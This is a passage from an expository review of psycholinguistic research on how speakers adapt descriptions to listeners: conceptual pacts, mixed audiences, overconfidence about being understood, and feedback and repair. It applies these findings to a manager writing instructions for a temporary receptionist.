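Across eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. They took 3.7 turns per figure at first and about one by the end. Most of the drop came between the first and second rounds. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards. One director first described a figure as a person "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the end called it "the ice skater".

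Descriptions got shorter partly because fewer cards remained as a round went on, so it took fewer words to tell the next card from the rest. In the first round, each successive card took about 4.6 fewer words than the one before. If this were the only cause, descriptions would have shortened just as steeply within the last round, but there the drop was only 0.4 words per card. By then the pair had settled on descriptions that worked no matter how many cards were left.

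In the first round, only 18% of placements needed just one description from the director and an "okay" from the matcher. By the fifth round, 88% did. Until then, directors often started with a description they weren't sure of and completed it with the matcher's help. Some gave it in pieces and waited for an "okay" after each piece. Others offered a first phrase, realized it was inadequate, and added to it before the matcher could object.

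Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this with what they call the literary model of reference, in which speakers talk as if they were writing to distant readers. They think it describes conversation poorly, though it fits the veterinary manager's note well enough.

### What happens when the partner changes

The director's descriptions may get shorter because of what the two partners have established together, or only because the director has had practice. Pairing the director with a second partner can distinguish these explanations. If practice is responsible, the director should keep using the short description with anyone.

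*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) begins with one of the earlier pairs, who used 54 words and six turns in the first round to identify a figure that "looks like they're trying to climb stairs". By the third round they needed 11 words. By the sixth they called the figure "stair climber" and needed only four words, including the matcher's "okay".

"Stair climber" could fit several of the figures to a newcomer, so Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had directors do six rounds with one matcher, then six more with another, using the same figures. They varied where the second matcher spent the first six rounds, with eight groups of three students in each arrangement. The last column of the table gives the share of opening descriptions that treated the figure as already familiar, such as "the stair climber" instead of "someone climbing stairs".

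| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Treated as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Watched the figures and listened by video from the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Sat behind the director, able to hear but not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
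| Did an unrelated task in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

From the start, directors took account of what the new partner had experienced. With matchers who had sat beside them, every director treated the first figure as familiar before the matcher had shown any knowledge of it.

Overhearing the conversation didn't help matchers who couldn't see the figures. They had heard "stair climber" several times but still didn't know which figure it meant. Similarly, a temporary worker may have often heard colleagues say they were cashing up but never watched anyone do it. A manager who assumes the worker understands the phrase because they recognize it will write too short a note. The directors didn't make this mistake, and used even more words with these matchers than with complete newcomers. They also took longer, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

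The difference between sitting beside the director and watching by video is harder to explain. Both kinds of matcher had seen and heard everything, and the directors knew it, but the first round with a matcher who had sat beside them took 70 seconds, compared with 128 for one who had watched on a screen. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that people in a conversation share responsibility for understanding it, even if they never speak, whereas a speaker can't be sure that someone in another room was following. That seems plausible, but some of the watchers may have paid less attention. The video groups were also the only ones run at a different university, though this probably matters little, since the groups didn't differ reliably in their first six rounds.

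Practice also helped directors, but mainly in the first round with a new partner. They used 40.7 words per figure in their first round with the first matcher and 30.4 in their first round with a complete newcomer. By the second round with each partner, they used 19.1 and 18.1. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no sign in the transcripts that directors tried to save time by announcing a label, such as "let's call this one the stair climber from now on".

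### Partners who bring their own knowledge

All the relevant knowledge in these experiments came from the previous half hour. But a temporary receptionist arrives with knowledge from years of other jobs, and the manager has to judge what the receptionist knows from whatever evidence there is.

In *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), Isaacs and Clark used the matching task with pictures of New York landmarks. Some directors and matchers knew the city and others didn't. Partners could judge each other's expertise almost immediately, and they adjusted their use of place names and descriptions to suit. Srinivas, Landau and Wilson cite the experiment in *Adapting to a listener with incomplete lexical semantics* (2017) as evidence that speakers avoid or supplement names they think a listener doesn't know.

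A director can use a place name to test the matcher's knowledge, much as Janarthanam and Lemon's system used jargon. A matcher who reaches for a card as soon as the director says "the Chrysler Building" probably knows other landmarks as well. The matcher can also learn about the director, since someone who describes the building as "the tall one with the pointy top" probably isn't a New Yorker.

Novices in the New York experiment also learned names from experts, which made later references more efficient. An expert who gives both a name and a description helps the novice immediately and lets them both use the name alone later. The manager can do the same in writing: "Cash up (count the till and check the total against the day's sales)." An experienced receptionist can stop reading at the bracket, and a beginner learns what the phrase means. This is an easy way to explain an unfamiliar term,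 but it doesn't work for a procedure that takes three pages to explain.

In a study by Srinivas and colleagues, speakers could not converse with the listener and could learn about it only from its choices. The 48 online participants saw displays in which two objects looked the same, such as two yellow circles. An arrow marked one of them, and the participant typed a description to help the listener, a computer program, pick it out. For half the participants, the program could interpret every spatial term. For the other half, it could not interpret "left" or "right", and it chose at random between the two matching objects if the description contained no other spatial term. Participants saw which object the program picked but were not told why.

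With the fully competent listener, participants relied on "left" or "right" alone in 69% of descriptions in the first third of the experiment and 73% in the last third. With the other listener, they did so in 57% of descriptions in the first third and 42% in the last. Srinivas and colleagues call this rapid adaptation because the difference had appeared within about the first 43 trials, after an average of 12 failures. That is rapid for people who had only wrong answers to learn from, but a manager would find it slow if it took 12 incorrect cash sheets to discover that a worker didn't know how to cash up.

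Participants adapted most when another description was easy to find. Many of them mentioned the box when the target was inside one. They kept using "left" and "right" much more often when the target differed from its twin only in horizontal position, even though "first" or "last" would have worked in every display.

Srinivas and colleagues accounted for this with a simple model. To estimate how much people favor each kind of spatial term, they used the descriptions given to the competent listener and those from a separate group of 19 students, who described each display in up to five ways. They subtracted one fixed penalty from "left" and "right" to represent the effect of failure. For displays that offered an alternative, the model's predicted frequencies correlated at 0.96 with what participants wrote. The penalty wasn't large enough to make "first" or "last" the more likely choice, because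 people rarely use those words for such displays.

The model's success also limits what the experiment can show about partner models. A speaker who drops words that have failed, with no beliefs about who is listening, would behave in much the same way. To show that participants had formed a belief about this particular listener, the experimenters would have needed to replace the listener partway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with their second matchers, and see whether participants went back to using "left" and "right".

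### Noticing the need and remembering who knows what

Speakers who can adjust to a listener may not realize that they need to. Horton and Gerrig (2002), in *Speakers' experiences and audience design*, argue that speakers must first notice the need and then overcome their preferences for repeating what they said last time and for being brief.

In one experiment, directors described picture cards to two matchers. In the early rounds, both matchers were present and each had a different part of the director's set. In the later rounds, the director worked with one matcher at a time and used the whole set, so some cards the director had already described were new to that matcher. Directors generally described the new cards differently from the ones the matcher already knew. They also adjusted more at the second change of partner than at the first, which suggests that they had learned from the first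 change what kind of description a newcomer needs.

On this account, a manager who has never written for a temporary worker will probably write a note that would suit the regular receptionist. The second note should be better if the manager hears what went wrong with the first.

Speakers also have to remember what each partner knows, which can be difficult when they have several. In *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production* (Horton and Gerrig, 2005), 24 directors described pictures of birds, dogs, fish and frogs to two matchers. Each director did four rounds with one matcher and four with the other, using different cards for each. For half the directors, the division was easy to remember, for example birds and dogs with the first matcher and fish and frogs with the second. The other directors described two animals of every kind to each matcher, so they had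 to remember which dogs they had described to whom. In the last two rounds, each matcher in turn worked with all 16 animals.

Horton and Gerrig counted how often directors put new details before or inside their earlier wording, as when "the bird with the yellowish underbelly" became "the skinny long bird with the yellowish spotted underbelly". They left out details at the end, which a director might have added only after the matcher hesitated. When the division of cards was easy to remember, directors reworked 57% of their descriptions for cards that were new to the matcher and 35% for familiar ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. When it was hard to remember, the figures were 44% and 36%, a gap of 8 points.

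Directors with the harder job took no longer to begin their descriptions; the average was 2.3 seconds in both groups. Horton and Gerrig think the directors could have worked out who had seen which card if they had stopped to think, but had little reason to, since a puzzled matcher could say so. Fewer than 1% of the cards ended up in the wrong place.

The writer of a note has the advantage of more time. The manager can take 20 minutes to recall what the agency said about the worker, while a director has a couple of seconds with someone waiting across the table. The manager also gains less from a hasty description, because a misunderstanding may last until Monday evening. The experiment doesn't show how much better people do when they have both the time and a reason to use it.

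### Speaking to several people at once

Sometimes a speaker addresses people who know different amounts, and no single description suits them all. The speaker can ignore the less informed listeners and use the short label, explain everything for their benefit, or choose something in between.

Yoon and Brown-Schmidt (2018), in *Aim Low*, found that a speaker with two listeners explains for the one who knows less. *Mechanisms of Conversation* (Yoon, 2016) describes an experiment of this kind with 20 groups. In each group, a director and a matcher agreed on labels for 16 abstract pictures over five rounds, while a third person did something else in another room. The director then described the pictures to the matcher, the third person, or both.

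When the informed matcher and the newcomer were both present, descriptions were as long as for the newcomer alone, and clearly longer than for the informed matcher alone. Yoon also counted descriptions that began with an "um", drew out the word "the", or added further phrases. On first mention, these made up 23% of descriptions for the informed matcher, 75% for the newcomer and 76% for the pair. The informed matcher's presence had one small effect, on word choice. Directors used different content words from the agreed label in 72% of descriptions for the newcomer alone and 59% for the pair.

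Explaining things for the newcomer needn't slow the group down for long. Directors used fewer words the second time they described the same picture to the pair, and the share of hesitant or extended descriptions fell from 76% to 27%. The informed matcher had to listen to one explanation, and then all three could use a shorter description.

In another condition, both matchers stayed in the room, but the director spoke to only one at a time, in random order. Directors switched between short descriptions for the informed matcher and long ones for the newcomer, and the other person's presence made no measurable difference.

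Yoon then tested larger groups that mixed informed and new listeners. With three listeners, directors gave shorter descriptions when one was new than when two were. With two new listeners, the descriptions were about as long as they would have been for a newcomer alone. With four listeners, descriptions were shorter when only one was new, and reached about the same length as for a newcomer alone once two were new.

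In these results and those from the experiment on pairs, directors gave full-length explanations when one of two listeners or two of four were newcomers, and slightly shorter ones when only one of three or four was. Directors seem to shorten their explanations for the informed listeners only when those listeners are in the majority. Even then, the reduction is small compared with the increase in length when a newcomer first joins the audience.

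Practice might explain part of this, since a director who has trained three matchers has gone through the pictures 12 times, and one who has trained a single matcher only four times. But directors who had trained two of the four matchers gave descriptions no shorter than those from directors who had trained one, despite twice the practice. Yoon also found that directors didn't shorten their descriptions when they started the training again with a second or third matcher.

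### How far a mixed group resembles one unknown listener

The manager has one reader who may be an expert or a novice, while a director in Yoon's experiments had a group that definitely contained both. If the losses from each reader add up, the best note for a group in which three quarters of the readers are experts is also the best note for one reader with a 75% chance of being an expert. The losses in the manager's example put the threshold at about 73%, so the short note is slightly better in both cases. The long note is better for a group of two experts and one novice, which is about 67% experts.

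By that calculation, the directors explained a little too much when three of their four listeners were informed. But Yoon's task was closer to the case of the ten branches, because every listener had to click on the right picture and one confused newcomer could delay the whole group. If the manager sends a note to three experts and a novice, all four get it right 26% of the time with the short note and 73% with the long one. The directors' behaviour looks sensible if everyone must succeed, although nobody asked them to weigh the drawbacks of explaining more or less.

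Probing helps when a speaker has one listener of unknown ability, but a speaker addressing a mixed group already knows that abilities vary, and the only complete solution is to talk to people separately. A newcomer in a group can also copy someone who seems to know what to do, while the temporary worker at the front desk has nobody to copy.

Yoon's directors had trained the informed matchers themselves and knew which matchers were informed, so their behaviour shows how people balance listeners' needs when they know what those needs are. It doesn't show whether a speaker who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the reader is a novice would write as if one of four readers were a novice. People may well give less weight to a novice who might not exist than to one who is sitting in front of them.

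### When the listener understands but can't do it

Every matcher in these experiments could move a card or pick out a picture, so a wrong choice nearly always meant a problem with the wording. The listener who didn't understand "left" and "right" comes closest to an exception. When it chose wrongly, a participant could conclude that it only lacked those words, in which case "first" and "last" would solve the problem. Or the participant could conclude that it had trouble with horizontal position in general, as some people do, and that it would be better to mention a different feature. Srinivas and colleagues considered whether participants had drawn the second conclusion, which would explain why so few tried "first" and "last". Their model fits the data without that assumption but doesn't rule it out.

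The same doubt arises whenever an instruction fails. If the cash sheet arrives with the wrong total, the worker may have misunderstood the note, or may have understood it but be bad at arithmetic. These experiments don't show how quickly speakers give up on rewording an instruction, or what convinces them that the wording isn't the problem.

These experiments also reveal little about how speakers generalize from one ability to another. A New Yorker who knows one landmark is likely to know others, but abilities don't always group together like this. A receptionist who balances the till accurately may be very bad at handling an anxious dog, and the manager couldn't tell that from the cash sheet.

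An experiment on how speakers adjust to a listener's abilities would need matchers who know the same words but differ in what they can do, for instance in a building task where some of them can't manage the smaller parts. It would also need to let the director give a matcher easier work. In the director and matcher task, the experimenter fixes the job in advance, so a director whose matcher keeps failing can change only the wording of the instructions.

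## Experiments in which speakers misjudge their listener

The directors in those experiments usually knew what their matcher had seen or heard, and a puzzled matcher could say so within seconds. When experimenters hurry the speaker or keep the listener from replying, speakers do much worse. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think speakers start from their own point of view and correct for the listener only when they have the time and a reason to. Others think speakers take the listener into account from the start, as far as their memory and the evidence allow.

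### Describing an object in a hurry

Suppose a speaker sees a big triangle and a small one and has to describe the big one. The speaker needs to say "the big triangle" if the listener sees both, but "the triangle" is enough if the listener can't see the small one. Horton and Keysar (1996) used this kind of setup in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* to test whether speakers base their descriptions on what both people can see or only on what they see themselves.

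With unlimited time, Horton and Keysar's speakers called the triangle big only when the listener could see the small one too. Under time pressure, what the listener could see made no difference. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan an utterance from their own view and only then check it against common ground, which a hurried speaker has no time to do.

Galati and Brennan (2010) describe a rival account, in which common ground is one of several influences on an utterance while the speaker is planning it. This could produce the same result, because the small triangle is right in front of the speaker, who has to remember that the listener can't see it, and a rushed speaker may give that memory too little weight. The finished description can't separate the two accounts because it doesn't show when the listener's view first affected the plan.

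Polichak and Gerrig commented on the experiment in *Common ground and everyday language use* (1998), and Keysar and Horton replied the same year in *Speaking with common ground*. Clark and Krych (2004) later made a broader criticism, grouping Horton and Keysar's model with others in which speakers design what they say without the listener's active participation. Clark and Brennan objected to Grice's maxim for the same reason.

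Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. In *Can you keep a secret?*, Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) found that offering speakers points or cash to keep the hidden object secret made them more likely to say "big". This slip rarely misleads anyone, since a listener who sees only one triangle will pick it. The manager is more likely to make the opposite slip and leave out something that only insiders know. In both cases, the speaker has trouble setting aside private knowledge.

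### Overestimating how much the listener understood

Speakers can also misjudge, after they have spoken, whether the listener understood them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly tested 40 pairs of people on 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist. The experimenters warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous. The speaker tried to convey one meaning of each sentence, then judged whether the listener had understood it.

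Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences. Speakers thought that 46% of those had come across as intended, but they wrongly gave up on only 12% of the ones that listeners understood. That works out at an expected success rate of about 72%, compared with an actual rate of 61%. (Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news article, presents the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but the other two figures rule that out.)

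Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the sentences to people who knew what each speaker had meant, and asked them which meaning they thought the listener had taken. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how often the listener understood. They knew the intended meaning as well as the speakers did, so that knowledge can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar thinks the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are being.

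Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers’ perceived communication effectiveness*, found that speakers overestimated their success when a listener was present but not when they read the sentences without one. A manager writing a note alone may still overestimate how clear it is. In earlier research on email, people who wrote sarcastic messages "heard" the sarcasm as they wrote and expected it to be obvious to the reader. The results for overhearers suggest having a colleague read the note, since even one who knows exactly what the manager means may be a better judge of it than the manager.

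In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) extended the problem to listeners who did not know the speaker's language. They first sat 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, mostly in Beijing, back to back. The speaker said 12 phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", each with one of four possible meanings chosen at random. The meanings included anger that the other person was late and suspicion of an affair. The speaker then judged whether the listener had picked the right meaning, and whether someone who knew no Chinese could do so from a recording. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings. A listener who guessed would get 25% right.

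| Listeners | Meanings they got right | Speakers thought they got right | Listeners thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

The Americans had English translations of the phrases and the four meanings, so they only had to judge from tone of voice which meaning the speaker intended. This makes their overconfidence less absurd than it first seems.

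The yes-or-no questions also exaggerate the gap. A listener who is 60% sure of every answer should say "yes, I got it right" every time, and will then seem to overestimate by 40 percentage points despite judging the odds correctly. But that listener would be right most of the time when they said yes. The Mandarin-speaking listeners were wrong 54% of the time when they said yes, and the Americans 62%, so the format can't account for all of their overconfidence.

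In the Mandarin pairs, 61% of the time both speaker and listener believed they had succeeded. They were wrong in about half of those cases, and neither had any reason to ask a question. Their confidence in a phrase also correlated only weakly with accuracy, at an average of 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers. A rule like Horvitz's, which has the listener ask when unsure, would have caught few of these errors.

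### Friends, spouses and familiar languages

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, found that closeness brings its own risk of misunderstanding, although the manager might expect fewer misunderstandings with the regular receptionist. They seated four people, either two pairs of friends or two married couples, in a circle facing outwards. Each person in turn read out ten ambiguous phrases and then guessed how many each of the other three had understood. "It's getting hot in here", for example, might be a request to open a window.

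Speakers expected their friend or spouse to understand much more than the strangers did. Friends understood only slightly more than strangers, and the difference could be chance. Spouses, married for 14 years on average, understood no more than strangers. Speakers gave a number out of ten instead of answering yes or no, so a yes-or-no format can't have produced this result.

Listeners also overlook a friend's perspective more often than a stranger's. In another of the experiments, students moved objects around a grid on instructions from a director who couldn't see some of the slots. If the director said to move the mouse, the student might see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse that was visible only to the student. Students glanced at the toy about equally often with a friend (63%) and a stranger (65%). But they were slower to correct themselves with a friend, and they moved the toy on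 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. This fits the theory that people start from their own view and correct it afterwards, at least when they are listening.

Friends can still communicate well, and Savitsky and colleagues don't conclude otherwise. A chef and sous-chef, for example, may need very few words in the kitchen. Misunderstandings start when people who understand each other well on one subject assume that they will on another. The manager and the regular receptionist can arrange the cashing up in two words, but may then completely misunderstand each other about the new insurance forms.

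Listeners can also overestimate how well they understand a half-familiar language. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) played ambiguous sentences to 116 Italians, in either Spanish or a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu, and gave them written translations. The Italians who heard Spanish chose the right intention 40% of the time but thought they had done so 80% of the time. Those who heard the dialect got 26% right, about chance, and thought they had got 54%.

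Familiarity helped the Italians somewhat, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In a second experiment, with Mandarin speakers, it didn't help. They got 30% right in the dialect, which is closer to Mandarin, and 32% in Spanish, yet they were more confident about the dialect. A receptionist who recognizes nearly every word in the manager's note may also overestimate how well they understand it, and is unlikely to call the manager to check.

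### What experts expect of beginners

Coon, Etz and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting the Use of Generalizations Based on Audience Expertise*, studied players of the online game League of Legends. Players often make generalizations, such as that one character gets more gold than another early in a game. An experienced player can tell from the matchup whether this happens nearly always or only slightly more often than not. The researchers found that beginners assume it happens most of the time whatever the matchup, so a generalization that holds only slightly more often than not will mislead them.

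The researchers asked 75 experienced players which generalizations they would use, telling some that the audience was a new player and others that it was an experienced one. A speaker who allowed for a beginner's ignorance would pass on only the more reliable generalizations, but the players hardly did this. In the researchers' model, players addressing an experienced player were more likely than not to use a generalization if they thought it was true at least 52% of the time. For a new player, the threshold was 54%. That difference may not be real, because a model with the same threshold for both audiences fitted the data better. An expert who thought something was true 60% of the time would usually say it to a beginner, who would take it to be true about 70% of the time.

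The players could not add "usually" or "but only just", and no beginner was present to show confusion. They might have done better in conversation, as people do when they explain New York landmarks to strangers. Coon and colleagues also point out that a beginner may be better off with a simple rule that is slightly too strong. Someone who hears that ducks carry avian flu will probably overestimate the risk, but the warning still works if its purpose is to stop them from handling ducks.

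In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) found that experts underestimated how many errors novices would make and how long they would take. This is one of the few findings that concern ability as well as knowledge. A manager who can cash up in ten minutes may tell a beginner to start at six when the beginner needs to start at five. However, predicting a novice's time is a different task from writing instructions, and an expert who predicts badly could still write good instructions.

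People have the same problem with plain facts. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The researchers describe people's own knowledge as consistently contaminating such estimates. One simple way to model this "curse of knowledge" is to place the speaker's estimate of a novice's chance of success somewhere between the true figure and the speaker's own:

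$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{own chance}+(1-w)\times\text{novice's true chance}$$

At $w=0$ the speaker has no bias, and at $w=1$ the speaker treats every novice as an expert. Suppose the manager would succeed with either note as often as an expert would, and the agency is equally likely to send an expert or a novice. The long note is then the better choice, but a manager with $w$ above about 0.45 will choose the short note even with correct arithmetic, because the bias has the same effect as mistaking a fraction $w$ of novices for experts.

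### Names the listener never learned

In *The effect of information overlap on communication effectiveness* (2007), Wu and Keysar studied 40 pairs of students. They taught one student in each pair, the director, invented names for 24 unusual shapes. Half of the partners learned 18 of the names and half learned six, and directors knew how much their partner had learned. The director then had to get the partner to pick out one shape from three.

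Directors whose partners knew 18 names used more names overall, including names that only the director had learned, than directors whose partners knew fewer. Live Science's *Study* reported that their partners were also twice as likely to ask for clarification. Wu and Keysar suggested that speakers estimate how much they and their partner know in common, rather than keeping track of which names the partner knows, and rely on their own knowledge if the overlap is large.

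Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus repeated the experiment and found the same basic pattern, but they also looked at how directors used the names. Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011) summarize the results in *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*. When both partners had learned a name, directors mostly used it alone. On the few occasions when they used a name the partner hadn't learned, they usually followed it immediately with a description, which they seem to have planned from the beginning rather than added as a hasty repair. Counting only the names would make "the Molget" and "the Molget, the one with three eyes" the same mistake, although the second gives the partner a description to work from.

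Later evidence counts against Heller and colleagues' suggestion that the directors might have been teaching the name in case the shape came up again. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) describes a further experiment in which directors knew that each item would appear only once, so teaching its name would be pointless. These directors combined names with descriptions more often, and said nothing afterwards to suggest that they had been teaching. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus think speakers often use the combination when they are unsure whether the listener knows a name.

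Some directors learned the shared names alongside their partner, while others learned them alone and relied on the experimenter's word that the partner had learned them too. The second group was much more likely to use a name the partner didn't know, without adding a description. The manager is in the second group's position, with only the agency's word for what the worker knows.

On balance, Heller and colleagues make the stronger case about whether speakers track individual names. Wu and Keysar's findings still stand that speakers use names more freely with a well-informed partner and that this comes with extra confusion. A description that follows an unfamiliar name may come too late to stop the listener from asking what the name means.

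### When misjudgement is likely

The two sides in the debate over egocentric speakers disagree less than their theories suggest. Grodner and Adler found that descriptions are extremely sensitive to what the listener needs but limited by the speaker's mental capacity, which either side could accept. The two sides still disagree about whether speakers consider the listener immediately or slightly later. That difference matters for a theory of speech, but much less for a manager who has an afternoon to prepare instructions.

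Starting from one's own knowledge isn't necessarily irrational. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus point out that people mostly talk to others who are fairly similar to themselves, especially in experiments that pair one college student with another. A speaker's own knowledge is then a reasonable first guess at what the listener knows. It is a bad guess when someone who has run a practice for years writes to someone who has never visited it.

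Savitsky and colleagues provide particularly good evidence that closeness causes overconfidence, because they had friends, spouses and strangers listen to the same words at the same moment. Horton and Keysar also varied time pressure directly, although the mistake they studied does little harm. The evidence that expertise causes misjudgment is less complete, because Coon and colleagues varied the audience but not the speaker's experience. They can't show that less experienced players would have adjusted any better.

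The effect of lack of feedback is harder to assess. The worst overestimates come from experiments in which listeners couldn't reply. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs could talk freely and made very few mistakes, but their task differed in many other ways. Keysar and Henly, Savitsky and colleagues, and Lau and colleagues didn't compare the same task with and without replies. Lau and colleagues apply their results directly to notes, emails and voicemails, and only tentatively to conversation.

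The phrases in these experiments are also ambiguous by design, and choosing the meaning at random removes the context that would normally show which meaning is intended. Someone who arrives half an hour late and hears "What have you been up to?" can probably tell what it means. The 44% success rate in Beijing therefore doesn't show how often people understand each other in daily life. But the participants knew that every phrase was ambiguous, and the manager and the worker won't get that warning.

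Some evidence comes from hospitals, where Chang and colleagues (2010) questioned junior doctors about how they handed over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information that the departing doctor considered most important, yet the doctors thought the handovers had gone well. Ren and colleagues describe this as 60% of the information being lost, which is too strong, because the incoming doctor may have heard the item and ranked something else above it. Still, the doctors were trained and responsible for these patients, and they did not notice that they disagreed about what mattered.

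## Studies of feedback and repair between people

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, compared the same Lego task with and without replies from the listener, which the experiments on overconfident speakers didn't do. They measured separately what a speaker gains from hearing the listener and from watching the listener work.

### The same task with and without replies

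One participant, the director, had a model of six to eight large blocks and told another, the builder, who couldn't see it, how to make a copy. The models didn't resemble anything, so the director couldn't say "build a bridge". The participants were Stanford students who didn't know their partners, and each pair built ten models. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks and hands. In another 14, a low barrier hid them, but the two could talk as much as they liked. Ten other directors recorded their instructions, and a builder later worked from each recording, pausing and rewinding at will.

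| | Building time per model | Models with a mistake | Blocks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, director sees the work | 90 seconds | 4% | 0.6% |
| Live, work hidden from director | 194 seconds | 5% | 0.8% |
| From a recording | 245 seconds | 39% | 12.5% |

When directors could see the workspace, pairs took half as long, but their accuracy hardly changed. Removing all contact led to about eight times as many wrong models and didn't save time. Directors spent another 274 seconds recording the instructions for each model, which brought the total to 519 seconds of people's time per model, compared with 388 for a live pair with a hidden workspace.

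The number of errors also varied widely among builders who used recordings, from two to all ten models wrong. No live pair with a hidden workspace got more than two of its ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the worst recording to a second builder. The first builder had got all ten models and 53% of the blocks wrong, and the second got nine models and 47% of the blocks wrong. That director therefore seems mostly responsible for the errors, though a test of one recording can't show how far this was true of the others.

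The manager's note might do better than these recordings because the manager can reread and rewrite it, whereas the directors were speaking off the cuff. Clark and Krych point out that novelists and reporters get no immediate feedback either, yet readers seem to understand them, presumably because such writers have learned through training and experience what causes confusion. The manager of a veterinary practice probably hasn't had that training or experience. The directors who made recordings also never found out how any of their models turned out, while the experimenter showed live pairs their mistakes after each model. But live pairs made so few mistakes that this can't have taught them much.

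### What the director learns by watching

For each block, the director had to get the builder to pick up the right piece and put it in the right place. When the director couldn't see the work, the builder had to show understanding in words. One director told a builder, Ben, to put a blue block on the four yellow ones farthest from him. Ben asked whether those were the ones closest to the green, then mentioned that the green still wasn't attached, and the director confirmed both points before going on. In a pair whose director could see the workspace, Betty placed the same block without speaking. Her director saw it in the right place and began the next instruction. Builders in this group completed five models while saying only one word per model.

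Clark and Krych timed how long pairs kept checking a block after it was in its correct final position. Checking took up 21% of the time when the work was hidden from the director and 5% when the director could see it. A short early report on the experiment, Krych and Clark's *Coordinating Hands, Eyes, and Voice* (1997), gives averages in seconds. Checking a block took 5 seconds with the work hidden and 1 second with it visible, and placing a block took 17 seconds with the work hidden and 10 with it visible. Pairs therefore saved 11 seconds per block when the director could see the work, 4 from less checking and 7 from faster placing.

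Builders placed blocks faster partly because they could ask questions with their hands. They held up a block for the director to inspect, which amounted to asking "This one?", or poised it just above the model, which amounted to "Here?" These two gestures made up 64% of the 332 actions that Clark and Krych counted in 16 video clips. (They had chosen pairs whose gestures were easy to see, so the share may be lower in general.)

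Listeners can gesture while the speaker is still talking, but they usually have to wait for the speaker to stop before asking a question aloud. On average, builders started moving a block into position about half a second before the director had finished describing where it went. Directors broke off at least 44 times to respond, and usually didn't finish the sentence. In one case, a builder tried four positions in four seconds while the director rejected the first three and accepted the last. Builders could also show that they needed more information by keeping a block well away from the model, and the director always responded by adding detail.

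Directors could also judge how fast to go by watching the builder. In the clips Clark and Krych checked for this, directors paused for more than two seconds 27 times, and in 22 of those pauses they were waiting for the builder to find, attach or detach a block. Watching someone cash up could also help the manager tell a misunderstanding from a lack of ability, because the manager could see whether the person was looking in the wrong drawer or struggling with the addition.

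A director who can see the work will also notice mistakes that the builder hasn't. A builder who confidently puts a block in the wrong place has as little reason to ask about it as the overconfident listeners in Beijing had. Pairs with a hidden workspace avoided this problem fairly well because builders like Ben described what they had done. A builder who says "okay" shows only that they think they have understood, but a description can show that they haven't. The manager will therefore learn more by asking the worker for a photograph of the first completed cash sheet than by writing "Call me if anything isn't clear."

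A second barrier, which hid only the partners' faces, made no measurable difference to the Lego task. Faces can matter in other settings. In *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction*, Hömke and colleagues (2025) had people answer questions from an animated figure. When the figure furrowed its brow during an answer, they spoke for several seconds longer. The Lego builders' faces probably added so little because their hands gave more precise information than a frown could.

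Using feedback also takes the speaker's time and attention. In their review, *Psycholinguistic perspectives on face-to-face conversation*, Holler and Kuhlen (2026) treat bodily signals as integral to how people convey meaning, but add that monitoring a listener for them takes mental effort. Clark and Krych's directors looked at the builder or the builder's blocks 55% of the time. They had nothing else to do, whereas a manager at a veterinary practice can't treat a dog while watching someone cash up.

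### Who notices a problem and who fixes it

Sociologists have studied the same process in recordings of ordinary conversation. Schegloff and colleagues found four combinations of who starts a repair and who finishes it:

- The speaker does both. A woman says "this year" and immediately changes it to "this quarter".
- The listener starts and the speaker finishes. Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan retreats to "Well he was."
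- The speaker starts and the listener finishes. A speaker can't remember the first name of a man called Watts, and the listener supplies "Dan".
- The listener does both. One student says that people were "playing around" in the gym, and the other changes it to "fooling around".

Speakers repair their own words, usually before finishing their turn, far more often than listeners do it for them. Clark and Brennan explain that self-repair takes less effort, because a speaker can change a word in passing, while a listener who steps in needs at least one extra turn and must then get the speaker to accept the change. Moerman (1977), in *The preference for self-correction in a Tai conversational corpus*, reported a similar pattern in Thai.

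A speaker may also discover the problem from the listener's reply. In one recording, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other person starts pointing them out. Annie realizes that they are talking about different things and explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. The other person hadn't noticed the misunderstanding, so would never have asked about it. The manager can fix a bad phrase before leaving the note, but can make Annie's kind of repair only after the worker does something that reveals the misunderstanding.

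### Three types of question

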